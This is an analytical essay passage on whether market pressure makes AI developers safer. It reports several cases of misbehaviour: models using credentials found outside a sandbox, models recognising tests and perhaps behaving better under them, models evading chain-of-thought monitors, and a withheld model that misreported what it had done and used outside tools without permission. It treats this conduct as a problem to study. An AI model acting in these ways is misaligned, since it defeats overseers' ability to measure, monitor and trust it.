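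Many users disliked GPT-6.2 Astra for reasons that overlap with these findings. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes most of the reaction as negative and complains that the model solves very hard problems but misjudges what the user wants and tends to extend tasks beyond their original purpose. This is one commentator's impression, not a survey. Altman promised to make the next models nicer to work with. The complaints will have helped safety if that means following the user's intentions more closely, but a friendlier tone could make matters worse, as Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warm.

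### What only a laboratory can find

Customers have nothing to inspect for some faults. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with deliberate gaps that an agent could exploit. Help Net Security reported that month that the model seldom used passwords or files from outside the sandbox, whereas the earlier Mythos 5 had often done so. A customer might catch an agent using such a password once, but could not estimate how often it would do so across thousands of unusual situations. Anthropic could measure both the fault and the improvement before any customer was harmed.

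But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's review of its system card.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model misbehaves in one, an apparent rate of 0.1%. If the model recognised 900 of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, the one failure came from the other 100, a rate of 1%. In ordinary use, with no test to recognise, the model would misbehave ten times as often as the results suggest. Over a million tasks, that is 10,000 failures instead of the expected 1,000.

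This is a worst case, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. But if it did behave differently, users could not easily tell. They see only how the model behaves with them, so they would have to compare the rate of misconduct across many instances with the developer's test results. They could not do this if the misconduct were also hidden.

Users can even see a model improve while a safeguard against its faults gets weaker. Developers use automated monitors to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs of misconduct. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but could evade these monitors when researchers instructed it to. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. Customers could notice that Astra obeyed its limits more often,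 but they would have no reason to notice that OpenAI had become less able to catch it when it didn't.

Monitoring also uses computing power that the developer could sell. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If every $100 of computing needs another $20 for monitoring, the same chips can handle about a sixth fewer requests. That is a considerable loss for a company already turning away subscribers for lack of capacity, and most customers will notice only a higher price or a longer wait.

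### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest than its predecessors with users about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

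No customer had a chance to complain, but the reaction OpenAI expected from customers could still have influenced its decision. Programmers would probably have run into both faults soon after the launch. OpenAI had also just advertised GPT-6 Astra's restraint, and it had already withdrawn one model, GPT-4o, after users turned against it. These are good reasons to think OpenAI worried about losing customers' trust.

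But expected customer reaction doesn't easily explain why OpenAI released other models with similar faults. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, the company released GPT-6.2 despite the omitted obstacles. GPT-6.1 may have been worse than either. If it wasn't, something other than customers' tastes must have changed, because programmers disliked disobedient agents in the summer as well.

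Political pressure had changed. In June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Rep. Ted Lieu cited unauthorised hacking as a reason to pass it within the year, according to an article his office reproduced. OpenAI then disclosed other cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

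Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A model that overstepped its limits would have been awkward to launch that week. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annual developer conference was also due the next day, so the company gave up a chance to impress some of its most valuable customers.

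But politics alone would have affected OpenAI's rivals too. In August, OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns days after Anthropic had insisted that its precautions were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies faced the same lawmakers and were preparing to go public. They may have acted differently because of OpenAI's recent breach, or because of what each had found in its own models.

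Liability could have had a similar effect. If GPT-6.1 had broken into another company's systems, the victim's lawyers could have shown that OpenAI's researchers had warned about that tendency. After the Hugging Face incident, such a claim was no longer hypothetical. Yet OpenAI had already published a comparable warning about GPT-5.6 and released it anyway, so a damaging document had not been enough to stop a launch. The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial.

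Conscience is harder to assess, because companies benefit from presenting their decisions as principled. Jain said that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", which by itself proves little. The company's pauses in training are better evidence. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach to strengthen its controls, and it paused training of its most advanced models again in September. OpenAI's own researchers raised the alarm about GPT-6.1. Some employees had also resigned, and former researchers had published warnings that spread widely, so even an executive who cared only about profit would have had to consider what the staff would tolerate.

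OpenAI might also have withheld GPT-6.1 but not GPT-5.6 on the consistent principle that a developer should tolerate less disobedience from a model that can break into well-defended systems. The company judged that GPT-6 Astra met its critical threshold for cybersecurity and that GPT-5.6 fell below it.

Political pressure after the breach and the researchers' own concern probably best explain the decision. The researchers discovered the faults, and the pressure made it much harder for OpenAI to release the model anyway. Fear of customers' reactions may also have contributed, but it explains the timing less well.

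OpenAI's later proposals also suggest that it doesn't expect customers to reward such caution. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It has since called for rules requiring every leading developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more capable systems. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. If customers reliably rewarded caution, a careful developer would have much less need for its rivals to follow the same rules.
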